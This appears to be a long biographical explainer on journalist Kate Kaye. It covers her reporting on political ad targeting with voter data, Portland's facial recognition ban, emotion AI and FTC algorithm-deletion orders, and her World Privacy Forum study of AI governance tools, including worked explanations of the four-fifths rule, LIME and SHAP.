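# Kate Kaye: from reporting on digital advertising and political data to AI governance research

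## Who is Kate Kaye, and what did they report about advertising and voter data?

Kate Kaye is a journalist and researcher in Portland, Oregon, who has written since about 1999 about how organisations collect and use data on people. She started in the advertising trade press and began covering online political advertising in 2002. In 2009 she published a book on how the US presidential candidates had used it in 2008. She later reported on facial recognition and business AI. Tech Policy Press lists her as deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group.

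### From freelance work to Advertising Age

Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, dates the start of Kaye's reporting on digital advertising to 2000, while ClickZ, a news site for digital marketers where she later worked, dates it to 1999. An older biography from Personal Democracy Forum supports the earlier date, crediting her with more than six years of freelance work on online advertising. She was associate editor there in 2005 and covered technology firms that served campaigns. In 2000, she began publishing her own column, The Lowbrow Lowdown, on how marketing affects culture and daily life.

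Kaye's freelance work ran in Advertising Age, Business 2.0 and several MediaPost titles, and from 2001 to 2004 she also edited Emerging Interest, an online resource on new marketing technology. She joined ClickZ in March 2006, became senior editor in the spring of 2008 and later managing editor, and left in October 2012. A month later she was at Advertising Age, the trade magazine usually called Ad Age, where she covered the data industry and was the main contributor to a section called DataWorks. She was still writing there in July 2016. She then moved to SalientMG, a communications firm, to lead strategy for its technology clients, the kind of company she had been covering, and to host a podcast about technology executives.

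### How an advert finds a voter

An online advertiser starts with records about people. It holds some itself, such as loyalty-card purchases, and buys others from a company that deals with the same people or from data brokers, who sell details like income, ethnicity and whether there are children in the home. *The role of digital marketing in political campaigns* (Chester and Montgomery, 2017) describes how software sorts these records into "segments", groups of people who share a trait. A list of names is little use on the web until someone connects it to devices, a step the trade calls onboarding. A data firm takes a record containing a postal or email address and links it to a cookie (a small piece of data that a website leaves in a browser), an internet address or some other identifier. When that browser next opens a page, an automated auction lasting milliseconds can decide which advertiser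 gets the space.

Campaigns also use the voter file, a database of registered voters. AdExchanger's *Political Ad Targeting Could Take A Hit* explains that the file includes names, ages, addresses, party registration and the elections in which each person voted. It does not show whom anyone voted for, because ballots are secret. Both national parties combine the files from all the states and add commercial data such as household income and shopping history.

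Before ad auctions took over, campaigns reached voters through the big web portals, and Kaye was asking about this practice by 2006. The archived copy of ClickZ's *Election '06* carries no byline, but her book repeats passages of it nearly word for word. To target voters this way, a party sent its voter file to an outside data firm, and AOL, Yahoo or Microsoft's MSN sent the firm its list of registered users, so neither side saw the other's list. The firm found the people on both lists and sent the portal codes showing which of its users were, for example, registered Republicans in one state. The portal then showed those users the party's adverts when they visited.

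ClickZ published the fullest account, *The Political Ad Practice Insiders Want to Keep Secret*, after the 2008 election, also without a byline. In September 2007 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sent its whole file to be matched against all three portals and ended up with more than 40 million voters it could reach. It first tried the list in Bobby Jindal's campaign for governor of Louisiana, which he won that October. An unnamed RNC insider told ClickZ that 76 percent of the people who interacted with the adverts, for instance by typing a zip code to find a polling place, later voted. The committee believed it had delivered thousands of votes.

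The 76 percent figure is not enough to support that claim. Someone who looks up a polling place probably already intends to vote, and the RNC's source gave no turnout figure for similar people who never saw the adverts. ClickZ did point out that it was nearly impossible to verify that the adverts were the only reason anyone voted.

Barack Obama's campaign was less enthusiastic. It wanted to reach Democrats in ten battleground states who voted irregularly, and an insider called the match rates "not super great". ClickZ gave an example in which 40 million matched voters might shrink to 10 million in battleground states, then to 5 million Democrats, then to perhaps half that after reliable voters were removed. Those who remained also had to have logged in recently. Campaigns & Elections' *Voter file digital ad targeting* says a vendor might match 60 or 80 percent of a voter file to cookies,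 and warns that some of those matches will be wrong. Newer services claim to do better. The Markup's *How Political Campaigns Use Your Phone's Location to Target You* (2022) reports that a company called El Toro claimed 95 percent confidence in matching names to internet addresses, using datasets it did not identify.

Few of the insiders Kaye approached in 2006 for the ClickZ articles would speak on the record, and a man at Aristotle International, a data firm that arranged matches, refused to speak even off the record. One consultant thought the practice was the kind of thing "smart people would keep to themselves". The portals worried about a backlash from users, while the campaign people mostly worried about tipping off the other party.

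AOL was the exception, and by October 2010 it was promoting the service to campaigns. ClickZ's *Republicans Tout Voter Data Matched Ad Targeting on AOL* reported that AOL charged a minimum of $25,000 a match. According to an anonymous consultant, Microsoft charged $50,000 and Yahoo required a minimum spend of $250,000. The article describes AOL's price as relatively low and discloses at the end that AOL sponsored ClickZ's politics section. ClickZ was right to disclose this, and the sponsorship matters because trade publications get some of their money from the companies they cover.

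The companies responded to privacy concerns by saying that nobody saw any names. AOL's Rena Shapiro said the firm could reach "user number 1587" and know only that the person was, for example, an independent. None of these three ClickZ articles quotes an outside privacy expert on whether that answer is good enough, but ProPublica's 2012 article *How Companies Have Assembled Political Profiles for Millions of Internet Users* does. William McGeveran, a law professor, said many people regard their political identity as more private than most other information about them. ProPublica also cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 86 percent of adults did not want political advertising tailored to their interests.

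### Campaign '08

Kaye's book *Campaign '08: A Turning Point for Digital Media*, published in early 2009, covers the same ground as the ClickZ section she had launched on the 2008 presidential race. She focused on paid advertising, which is easier to measure than the Facebook, YouTube and blog activity that most coverage credited with making the election the most digital yet. She examined what adverts the campaigns bought, where they placed them, whom they targeted and what they hoped to gain. According to ClickZ's *Campaign '08*, she drew on her own tracking of the adverts and spending, and on information from people inside the campaigns.

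To calculate what the campaigns spent on online advertising, Kaye went through hundreds of pages of campaign finance filings to the Federal Election Commission and added up thousands of entries. In ClickZ's *Google Grabbed Most of Obama's $16 Million in 2008*, published that January, she reported that Obama had spent over $16 million for the year and John McCain about $3.6 million. Google received an estimated $7.5 million of Obama's money, about 45 percent. Yahoo was second with $1.5 million, and Facebook received $643,000 despite the attention it got.

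Obama's total is more reliable than McCain's. Obama's campaign itemised its payments to media companies, while McCain's paid a consultancy, Connell Donatelli, without showing where the money went next. In an earlier article, *McCain Camp Spent Fraction of Obama's Online Ad Budget*, ClickZ estimated McCain's spending at $1.53 million by subtracting about 10 percent for fees from the $1.7 million the consultancy had received. Later filings more than doubled that estimate. Obama's figure also doubled from the nearly $8 million reported in ClickZ's *Obama's Online Ad Spend Approached $8 Million*, partly because October payments to Google had not yet appeared. Both totals are careful estimates from incomplete records, but they are good enough to show that Obama outspent McCain online by something like four to one.

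The longest account of the book's contents is Mark Pack's *Book review* for Lib Dem Voice, a British political site. Kaye found that both campaigns used adverts overwhelmingly to build their organisations, by raising money and collecting email addresses, and rarely to persuade. Obama's adverts carried a near-constant "Join Us" message, and his campaign repeatedly asked the people who signed up to take part as well as to donate. In Kaye's telling, McCain's campaign still treated the internet mainly as a way to raise money, as it had with great success in 2000. His adverts were more scattered, built around petitions and surveys on subjects like pork-barrel spending.

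Obama's campaign also bought space in unusual places. It put early-voting adverts into video games for players in ten battleground states and advertised on telephone directory services. Kaye credits organisation as well as money. Obama had 95 people on his internet team, compared with seven on George W. Bush's winning campaign in 2004. Obama's team "got to sit at the big kids' table", while McCain's capable web staff worked outside the inner circle. At the time, ClickZ explained part of the gap by noting that McCain had accepted public funding, whose rules limited his fundraising, and Obama had not.

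Even so, spending on online advertising was only 6 percent of spending on television advertising. Kaye attributes this partly to the way political consultants were paid, since they earned a commission on television adverts but not on online ones. ClickZ's *Web Ads Mattered More than Ever in '08 Election* adds that campaigns saw television as the medium that changes minds and the web as closer to direct mail. The same article cites a forecast by the research firm Borrell Associates that all political advertisers together would spend $17.7 million online in 2008. By Kaye's later count, Obama and McCain alone spent more than that.

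Pack's review in Lib Dem Voice was favourable, with reservations. He found the book full of useful detail, but heavier on description than analysis, a bit repetitive and marred by typos. He thought Kaye asked the right questions but didn't give much space to the answers. The ClickZ section on which Kaye had built her coverage was a finalist for a Neal Award, a prize for the business press, and ClickZ's parent company named her its journalist of the year.

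Barnard and Kreiss (2013), in *A Research Agenda for Online Political Advertising*, take their 2008 spending totals from Kaye and a 2004 figure of $29 million from her 2006 article. The 2004 figure covers political advertisers in general, while the 2008 totals cover two candidates, so setting them side by side makes it look as if spending fell when it probably didn't. Barnard and Kreiss, who drew on interviews with Obama's head of internet advertising, also describe Obama's adverts as an effort to convince undecided voters as well as to mobilise supporters, which gives persuasion a larger part than Kaye does. She worked largely from the adverts she could see, and observers can easily miss adverts shown only to selected voters.

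### Data reporting at Ad Age

In "Election Embeds", published on 10 December 2012 during her first weeks at Ad Age, Kaye reported that Google and Facebook had provided staff to work with the presidential campaigns. An advertising executive told her he found it troubling that Google, which already controlled so much of the supply of advertising space, might now have a say in how campaigns spent their money. *Partisan Programming* (2018), by the Washington watchdog Campaign for Accountability, quotes his comment on its first page. The group identified 70 people at Google and YouTube and 32 at Facebook whose online profiles showed political work, and argued that the free help amounted to an undisclosed way of gaining influence. Facebook replied that this was ordinary sales support of the kind it gave commercial clients.

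In October 2015 she reported that mobile phone carriers were licensing data about their customers to companies such as SAP and IBM. AdExchanger's *The Value Of Telco Data; Ad Blocking Doomsday* (2015) repeated her report that one SAP product took in up to 300 events a day from the phones of each of 20 to 25 million subscribers. This time Kaye quoted an expert who challenged the claim of anonymity. In a passage that LISNews reproduced, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that carriers were running an enormous risk. He and others told Kaye that removing names often fails because someone can trace even a scrambled identification code back to a home address, an objection that also applies to user number 1587.

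Kaye returned to voter files in April 2016, reporting that Data Trust, the RNC's exclusive data supplier, had made agreements with Google, Facebook and seven other firms. Conservative groups could now work directly with those companies to target adverts using the party's voter histories. The agreements did not include individual campaigns' own voter scores. The Democrats had started a comparable programme the previous August. Matching voter data had required weeks of contracts in 2007, and a list of millions to make it worthwhile, but by 2016 the parties were offering it as a largely ready-made service.

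Google set its own rules on voter-file targeting and reversed them twice. In 2012, ProPublica found that Google avoided such targeting because it considered political beliefs sensitive personal information. By 2016, Data Trust listed Google as a partner. In 2019, Google reversed again and barred political advertisers from combining voter lists with its data about users, which infuriated the Trump campaign, according to The Hill's *Trump campaign, RNC blast Google political ads policy as ‘voter suppression’*.

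Chester and Montgomery, who cite three of Kaye's Ad Age articles, argue that the industry writes self-regulatory rules to avoid restricting its own business practices. Kaye does not make that argument in these articles, but she does show that voters were relying on private contracts and the companies' word that they had removed the names. Chester and Montgomery draw their general case against self-regulation from other work, including a 2011 history of its failures by Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon, published by the World Privacy Forum, which Kaye later joined.

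## What did Kaye report about facial recognition and business AI?

By 2020 Kaye was a freelance reporter in Portland, where the city council was preparing to ban facial recognition. The software identifies people by comparing an image of a face with stored images. Companies that matched voter files had answered privacy concerns by saying that nobody saw any names, but makers of facial recognition couldn't say this because their product is meant to identify people.

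### Portland's ban

Kaye covered Portland's proposed ban on facial recognition for the news sites GeekWire and OneZero, and made a podcast about it called *Banned in PDX* for the local radio station XRAY.FM. (PDX is Portland's airport code and a common nickname for the city.) In *Guest post* (2020), written for the Portland technology blog Silicon Florist, she explained that the proposal was new because it would also cover shops, banks and hotels, whereas San Francisco, Oakland and Boston had banned the technology only for their own agencies. She invited business owners who supported or opposed the ban to speak to her for an episode on the opposition.

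Three convenience stores in Portland already had facial recognition at their doors. All three belonged to Jacksons Food Stores, an Idaho chain, which first used it at a store in southeast Portland in November 2018, according to Biometric Update's *The next battleground for facial recognition*. A camera captured the face of everyone who approached, and the door stayed locked if the software matched the face to a stored image of someone who had committed a crime at a Jacksons store. A sign told customers to look at the camera. A reporter from the television station KGW looked straight ahead, and the doors opened. Kaye reported in one episode that former police officers had helped create the software.

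The council unanimously passed two ordinances on 9 September 2020. The first barred city bureaus, including the police, from acquiring or using facial recognition, and took effect at once. The second barred private businesses from using it in "places of public accommodation" from 1 January 2021. These cover stores, restaurants and hotels, according to the law firm Hunton's *Portland, Oregon Becomes First Jurisdiction in U.S. to Ban the Commercial Use* (2020). An earlier draft would have let airlines work with US border officials to scan travellers' faces, but the council dropped that exemption, according to a VentureBeat report quoted in Silicon Florist's *Roundup* (2020). People harmed by a business that breaks the ban can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

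Both ordinances state that facial recognition has a disparate impact, a US legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Much of the evidence concerned errors. Public News Service cited a federal study in which facial recognition was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of colour. That figure is a worst case, not an error rate for the software at the Jacksons doors, but a wrong match there would lock out an innocent customer. Lia Holland of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, worried instead that people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen credit card number.

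*Portland's facial recognition ban*, published in GeekWire, gives the opponents' case in the most detail. The Portland Business Alliance and the Technology Association of Oregon supported the aim of racial and gender equity, but called the ban on private-sector use "harmfully too broad". They wanted an exception for people who agree to a scan, for example to check in at a hotel. The Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exemption for banks but didn't get one. The Security Industry Association argued that touchless entry protected workers during the pandemic, and that hospitals could use the technology to identify unconscious patients. Some opponents feared frivolous lawsuits against small businesses, and many preferred a temporary moratorium.

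More accurate software would weaken the argument for the ban based on errors, but it would also make people easier to track, which worried the ban's supporters just as much. The business groups' consent proposal works fairly well for a hotel guest who chooses a scan over a queue, but it would have done little for customers at Jacksons, who could only agree to the camera or shop somewhere else.

In the podcast's last episode, Kaye reported that the ban had led the convenience store chain Jacksons to consider closing its stores overnight. Jacksons later faced a lawsuit that InfoLawGroup, in *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires*, understood to be the first under the ordinance. The complaint alleged that three of the chain's 33 Portland stores used facial recognition.

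The ban appears to still be in force in 2026. In August 2024, a city spokesman said that many of the concerns behind it were "still relevant" (Willamette Week, *The Photo-Verification System at the New Nightclub Badlands Prompts Questions About Privacy*, 2024). An undated City of Portland page also presents the ban as current policy. One reason it lists for the ban is a lack of services that certify and audit facial recognition, which is close to the problem Kaye later studied at the World Privacy Forum.

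### RedTail and Amazon's lobbying

Kaye also published her own reporting on her website, RedTail, also listed in her biographies as RedTail AI and RedTailMedia.org. She founded it to explain AI concepts and follow disputes about technology ethics, according to *Protocol taps Kaye as senior reporter* (Ahmed, 2021).

One RedTail investigation looked at who was arguing against the Portland ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had published an opinion piece in The Oregonian, a Portland newspaper, promoting facial recognition as a way for police to find missing persons and catch identity thieves. RedTail reported that Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, sat on ITIF's board, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon launches low-key campaign to derail Portland face-scanning law*.

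The sheriff's office in Washington County, which neighbours Portland, used Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition, from June 2016 until June 2020, when Amazon suspended police use of it for a year. Kaye reported in *Banned in PDX* that the office had paid almost nothing for it. Her episode on police use included interviews with the sheriff's office and ITIF.

Amazon was also lobbying the city directly, which it had never done before. OneZero first reported that the company had spent $12,000, and the total had reached $24,000 by the time of the vote. Amazon gave no public testimony on the ban and declined to comment to GeekWire. Jo Ann Hardesty, the commissioner who helped lead the push for the ban, told OneZero that Amazon was "concerned about their bottom line". Input's *Amazon unsurprisingly against Portland's opposition to facial recognition software* repeated her remarks.

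Kellogg's board seat is evidence that Amazon and ITIF were connected, but not that Amazon asked for the opinion piece. Apple and Microsoft had people in similar positions there, and ITIF may well have held the same view without any of them. Still, readers of The Oregonian had good reason to want to know about the connection. The lobbying figures are firmer evidence because they come from public records, but the sums are tiny for Amazon, and the lobbying failed.

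### Emotion AI in sales calls and classrooms

Kaye returned to a staff job as platforms, data and privacy reporter at Digiday, a trade publication about media and marketing. She covered Google, Facebook and the data business behind online advertising, close to her old subject at Ad Age. In October 2021 she moved to Protocol, a technology news site, as senior reporter on AI and data.

In April 2022 Kaye reported that Zoom planned to offer emotion AI, software marketed as able to infer people's feelings from their faces, voices or behaviour. The first customers would be sales teams, who find it harder to judge people's reactions over video. Techdirt's *Intel Wants To Add Unproven ‘Emotion Detection’ AI To Distance Learning Tech* credits her with breaking the story. She also described products from two smaller companies, Uniphore and Sybill. Investors had put $400 million into Uniphore that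 February, according to Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform* (2022).

Zoom had just launched a more limited product called Zoom IQ for Sales, which analyses a call after it ends. Digital Trends' *Zoom's AI tech to detect emotion during calls upsets critics* lists among its measures how much people talked and listened, how fast they spoke, how patient they were, and their "sentiment and engagement". Zoom was still researching how to build emotion recognition into later products, and it pointed Protocol to studies suggesting that the technology had improved.

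Critics of emotion AI say that nobody can reliably tell what a person feels from outward signs. People express themselves through many small movements of the face and body, so some researchers think reducing those movements to a single label such as "bored" is a mistake. Studies have also found that the way people show anger, fear or surprise varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person.

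More than 25 rights groups made a similar case to Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, in May 2022. In Fight for the Future's *Letter to Zoom on Emotion Analysis Software* (2022), they argued that the software would discriminate against disabled people and some ethnic groups, because its makers assume that everyone uses the same expressions, voice patterns and body language. They also warned that employers and schools might punish people for "expressing the wrong emotions", and asked Zoom to rule out emotion AI by 20 May.

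They had some reason for hope, because Zoom had given way to public pressure before. It had dropped a feature that tracked whether people in a meeting had clicked on another window, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. But when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited the company to answer the letter on 29 June, it did not respond, according to the centre's *Zoom did not respond to a letter*.

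The letter is more convincing about Zoom's plans than about everything it was already selling. Measuring how long a salesperson talks doesn't require inferring anyone's feelings. Sentiment and engagement scores are harder to defend, and Zoom warned that its data might contain inaccuracies.

Kaye's next story on the subject, published on 17 April 2022, covers the science in more detail. Intel and Classroom Technologies, which sells virtual school software called Class, planned to test a system meant to tell teachers whether students were bored, distracted or confused. It combines images from a student's camera with information about what the student is working on. To train it, Intel recorded students in real classrooms and hired psychologists to watch the videos and label the emotions they saw. The researchers kept an example only when at least two of three labellers agreed.

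The software learned to reproduce psychologists' judgments of what students were feeling, which could be wrong even when the psychologists agreed. According to Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022), Intel did not assess whether the system's results matched students' actual emotions. Sinem Aslan, an Intel research scientist, said the team had looked at how much a teacher could trust the system. Some teachers in an earlier Intel trial found it useful, although the comment Kaye quoted came from a document Intel supplied.

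Angela Dancey, who teaches English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Kaye that students' faces reveal little even in person. She asks students to write down whatever still confuses them. She also pointed out that the system needs students to keep their cameras on, which can cost them money if they connect through a mobile phone. She predicted that most university teachers would find the system "morally reprehensible". Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said a school could use the results to penalise students, regardless of what Intel intended.

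Aslan replied that Intel wanted to help teachers see when students needed help, and did not want a surveillance system. Michael Chasen, who runs Classroom Technologies, conceded that the technology was probably not mature. Four days after the article came out, Intel added that it had "no near-term plans to productize the technology". Techdirt, which quoted the story at length, wrongly blamed Zoom for the classroom plan. Class runs on top of Zoom, but the partnership was between Intel and Classroom Technologies.

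Companies have kept developing emotion AI since then. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes MorphCast, an app that analyses people's emotions in meetings. In August 2026, The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* reported on patents for such tools but noted that most patents never become products.

### Orders to delete algorithms

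At Digiday, Kaye had begun following a penalty that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was starting to use. The FTC ordered companies that had gathered data by deception to destroy the algorithms trained on it as well as the data itself, because a company that deleted only the data would still have the software.

The FTC did this in 2019 to Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that had misled Facebook users about how it would use their information, and in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app maker that had allegedly used facial recognition without people's consent. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter told Kaye in July 2021 that she wanted penalties to address the reasons companies collect data they shouldn't.

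Kaye expanded on the subject in a two-part Digiday podcast, *Kill Your Algorithm*. The first episode centres on a weaker settlement with Flo Health, the maker of the period-tracking app Flo. The FTC alleged that the company had shared users' intimate details with companies such as Facebook and Google after promising not to. The FTC required Flo Health to ask permission in future and to tell users what had happened, but did not fine it. The company also kept its algorithm, because users had agreed to let it use their data for predictions. In a statement to Kaye, the company said it had never sold user data or shared it for advertising, and that the settlement was no admission of wrongdoing. Pam Dixon, the executive director of the World Privacy Forum, where Kaye later became her deputy, described the calls the group had received from upset users.

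Kaye returned to the story at Protocol in March 2022, after a third case. The FTC and the Department of Justice had accused WW, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting data from children as young as eight through an app called Kurbo, without their parents' permission. WW had to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In a Marketplace interview, *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?* (2022), Kaye explained why some people thought having to destroy algorithms would deter companies more than a fine, which they can treat as a cost of doing business.

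The FTC required compliance reports, but Kaye acknowledged that she could not say how the agency would check that an algorithm had been deleted. A company may have copied the data to many places and used it in several products. Nothing prevents the company from building a similar system again with properly collected data.

Kaye said that everyone she had spoken to in privacy and policy expected the FTC to use the penalty again. The penalty's future now looks less certain. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Mark Meador, a more recent commissioner, has described such deletions as among "the more extreme measures", although he said all options were still open.

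### The end of Protocol

Kaye also wrote a June 2022 article for Protocol on AI fairness tools, a subject she returned to at the World Privacy Forum. Earlier, as a freelancer, she wrote OneZero's report on the 2020 Portland vote. Her biography on the site of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, *Kate Kaye*, lists two articles she wrote for the association, on synthetic data and telehealth, and mentions appearances on NPR programmes such as On the Media. Her biography on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Kate Kaye*, lists MIT Technology Review, NPR and Bloomberg CityLab among the outlets she has worked for.

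Protocol closed in November 2022, less than three years after its launch. It employed around 60 people, according to Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022), and earlier that year its president had talked about adding 25 more. In a CNN report carried by KRDO (2022), people familiar with the decision said that the advertising market had tightened, especially in technology, and that the site would fall well short of its revenue goals. Like ClickZ before it, Protocol had depended partly on advertising from the industry it covered.

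## What did Kaye and Pam Dixon find wrong with tools for governing AI?

Kaye joined the World Privacy Forum as deputy director in February 2023, three months after Protocol closed. Pam Dixon, the group's founder, had known her for years as a reporter on data, according to Biometric Update's *Prominent digital identity groups Kantara, WPF, Bitkom add leaders*. In its own notice, the World Privacy Forum credits Kaye with exposing "the earliest forms of online political microtargeting". The group studies privacy, identity systems, health data and AI. Its earlier work on automated scoring includes *The Scoring of America* (2014), in which Dixon and Robert Gellman described the many unregulated scores that rate people on things like frailty and purchasing power.

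Kaye had already written about the subject of her first big project there. On 18 June 2022 Protocol published her article *Why AI fairness tools might actually cause more problems*, about software that checks AI systems for bias using a US hiring guideline, the four-fifths rule. According to We Count's summary, she reported that turning the guideline into code had sometimes backfired because it took human judgment out of the decision. Monitaur, an AI governance company, said the article began to describe flaws in a rule that corporations and government both use widely. Ten months later Kaye and Dixon looked for the same rule in tools that governments publish.

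### The survey

In *Risky Analysis* (December 2023), Kaye and Dixon reviewed the tools that governments and international bodies offer to people who have to check AI systems. They define an AI governance tool as a "socio-technical" tool for mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks in a way that puts the principles of trustworthy AI into practice. The definition covers practical guidance, self-assessment questions, step-by-step procedures, technical frameworks, software and scoring systems, but not laws or regulations. Many tools combine several of these elements. With Dubai's tool, for example, an organisation answers yes or no to statements about its own AI system, and the tool uses those answers, which nobody audited in 2023, to produce scores for fairness, accountability and transparency.

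The research ran from late April to 31 October 2023. Kaye and Dixon read the tools' documentation, reviewed scholarly work from 2017 to 2023 on measuring fairness and explainability (how well people can learn why an AI system produced a given output), and interviewed researchers including Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. They looked at more than 30 tools and related efforts in 13 countries and found that 18 fully met their definition. They searched those 18 for three methods that scholars had criticised: the four-fifths rule and two techniques for explaining a model's output, SHAP and LIME.

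Seven of the 18, or just over 38%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one.

| Publisher and tool | Methods Kaye and Dixon found |
|---|---|
| Chile's procurement agency, standard bidding terms | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank, data science handbook | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
| India's NITI Aayog, principles for responsible AI | SHAP, LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, Veritas | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME |
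| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, AI Verify | AI Fairness 360, SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office, accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 |
| OECD, catalogue of tools and metrics | 15 entries |

Kaye and Dixon included Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, two free software packages for measuring bias, because each contains a version of the four-fifths rule. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts as one tool in the total, but at least 12 items in its catalogue use SHAP or LIME, and three more are fairness packages.

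Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", borrowing the term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. A drug may still work off-label, but the evidence for its original use doesn't show that it will.

### The four-fifths rule in numbers

Four US agencies set out the rule in 1978, in guidelines on how employers select staff. To apply it, an employer divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally take a result below 0.8 as evidence that the selection procedure has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

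Suppose a firm hires 60 of 100 men who apply and 45 of 100 women. Dividing 45% by 60% gives 0.75, so the firm fails. A smaller firm that hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women gets 0.67, which looks worse, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. If that firm had picked ten of its twenty applicants at random, the gap would have been at least as big about two times in three. A very large employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women gets 0.84 and passes, even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap, which is about eleven times as large as the typical random variation for groups of that size.

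The ratio also gives odd results when an employer hires very few applicants or nearly all of them. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the test over a difference of half a percentage point, while the second passes at 0.81 despite a difference of 17 points, even though it turns away 27% of Black applicants and only 10% of white ones.

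The agencies knew the rule was rough. Under their guidelines, smaller differences can sometimes count as adverse impact, and larger ones may not when the numbers are small. The agencies wanted a quick way to decide which employers to look at, at a time when few investigators could run a statistical test. California had used the 80% figure since 1972, and according to one participant, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%.

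US courts have never treated the rule as the legal test. An employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.8 or win one with a ratio below it, and judges usually give more weight to tests of whether chance could explain the gap. Even if the gap is convincing, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the employer as well.

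### From guideline to software

In 2015 a group of computer scientists led by Michael Feldman rewrote the rule as a formula. A set of decisions "has disparate impact" if

Pr(yes | minority group) ÷ Pr(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where each term is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, compare this with the 1978 text and find that the meaning changed at almost every step. They had circulated an earlier version (2022) of the argument four months before Kaye's Protocol article. The guidelines say a low ratio will "generally be regarded" as evidence, while the formula makes it the definition. The guidelines concern hiring and promotion, while the formula applies to any yes-or-no decision. And the guidelines compare each group with whichever group does best, but the formula compares a minority with the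 majority, so it misses the problem when a minority group does best and the majority loses out.

Programmers then built the threshold into packages that anyone can download. Aequitas treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applies that range to other measures too, such as how often a model wrongly flags people in each group. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes a "Disparate Impact Remover" whose documentation cites the 2015 formula. Watkins and Chen report at least 600,000 downloads of fairness toolkits by February 2022. More than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one package they praise for not suggesting an 80% threshold. But they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and took 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead.

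Singapore's AI Verify is Kaye's main example of how the four-fifths rule spread. The government launched it in 2022 as software that companies run on their own models, and a pilot document from that year lists IBM's AI Fairness 360 among its components. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that AI Verify had incorporated the IBM package "at some point in their process". The connection to the rule is indirect, because AI Fairness 360 contains several methods for reducing bias and a company could use AI Verify without running the one that draws on the rule.

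The Monetary Authority of Singapore's Veritas guidance is a clearer case, because it was the only one of the 18 tools to name the rule directly. It presents the rule as a way to measure disparate impact, but it is for banks and insurers in Singapore, where US employment guidelines have no force. Kaye told Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, that she and Dixon didn't know enough about the tool to say how much difference the reference made.

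Developers adjusting their models to hit a target number is a bigger worry than the odd misplaced citation. Raghavan and Kim describe companies that test a hiring model, remove the inputs that contribute to a gap between groups, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A company can also choose the cut-off score that brings the groups' pass rates closest, even if the ranking still favours one group. If a recruiter later works down that ranking, passing doesn't help the people at the bottom. These companies may be acting in good faith, but a model built to pass the test leaves a plaintiff with less evidence, whether or not it treats people fairly.

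### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

LIME and SHAP try to show how much each input contributed to one output, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Both work on almost any kind of model, which is a large part of their appeal.

LIME, which dates from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the refused application, for example with a little more income or a shorter job history. It runs each copy through the bank's model. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports how strongly each input counts in that formula.

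The formula describes the model only near that one application, and it can mislead even there if the model's behaviour changes sharply. Kaye and Dixon also point out that LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so running it again on the same application can produce a different explanation. A developer can make LIME reuse the same random choices, but that only hides how much the explanation depends on them.

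SHAP is based on an older idea, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide credit for a joint result among the players in a game. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the result.

Say a bank scores applicants out of 100 and the average score is 50. Knowing only an applicant's income would raise the expected score to 70, and knowing only her years in work would raise it to 60. Knowing both gives her actual score of 90. The calculation adds the inputs in every possible order:

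- Income first: income adds 20 points, then years in work add 20.
- Years in work first: they add 10 points, then income adds 30.

Averaging the two orders gives income 25 points and years in work 15, which add up to the whole 40-point difference between her score and the average. Simpler methods often don't account for the whole difference. But the number of combinations doubles with every added input and passes a million at 20, so the software often has to estimate the points.

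Scholars object less to SHAP's arithmetic than to the inputs people choose for it and the conclusions they draw from it. Someone has to decide which inputs count as players. Suppose the bank's records list both annual and monthly income, which carry the same information. Neither the applicant nor her score of 90 has changed, but the same averaging now gives each income figure about 12 points and years in work about 17, so years in work moves to the top of the list.

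Users also often misread the results. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. In the example, the 25 points are the part of one score attributed to income. They don't show how much a pay rise would help the applicant.

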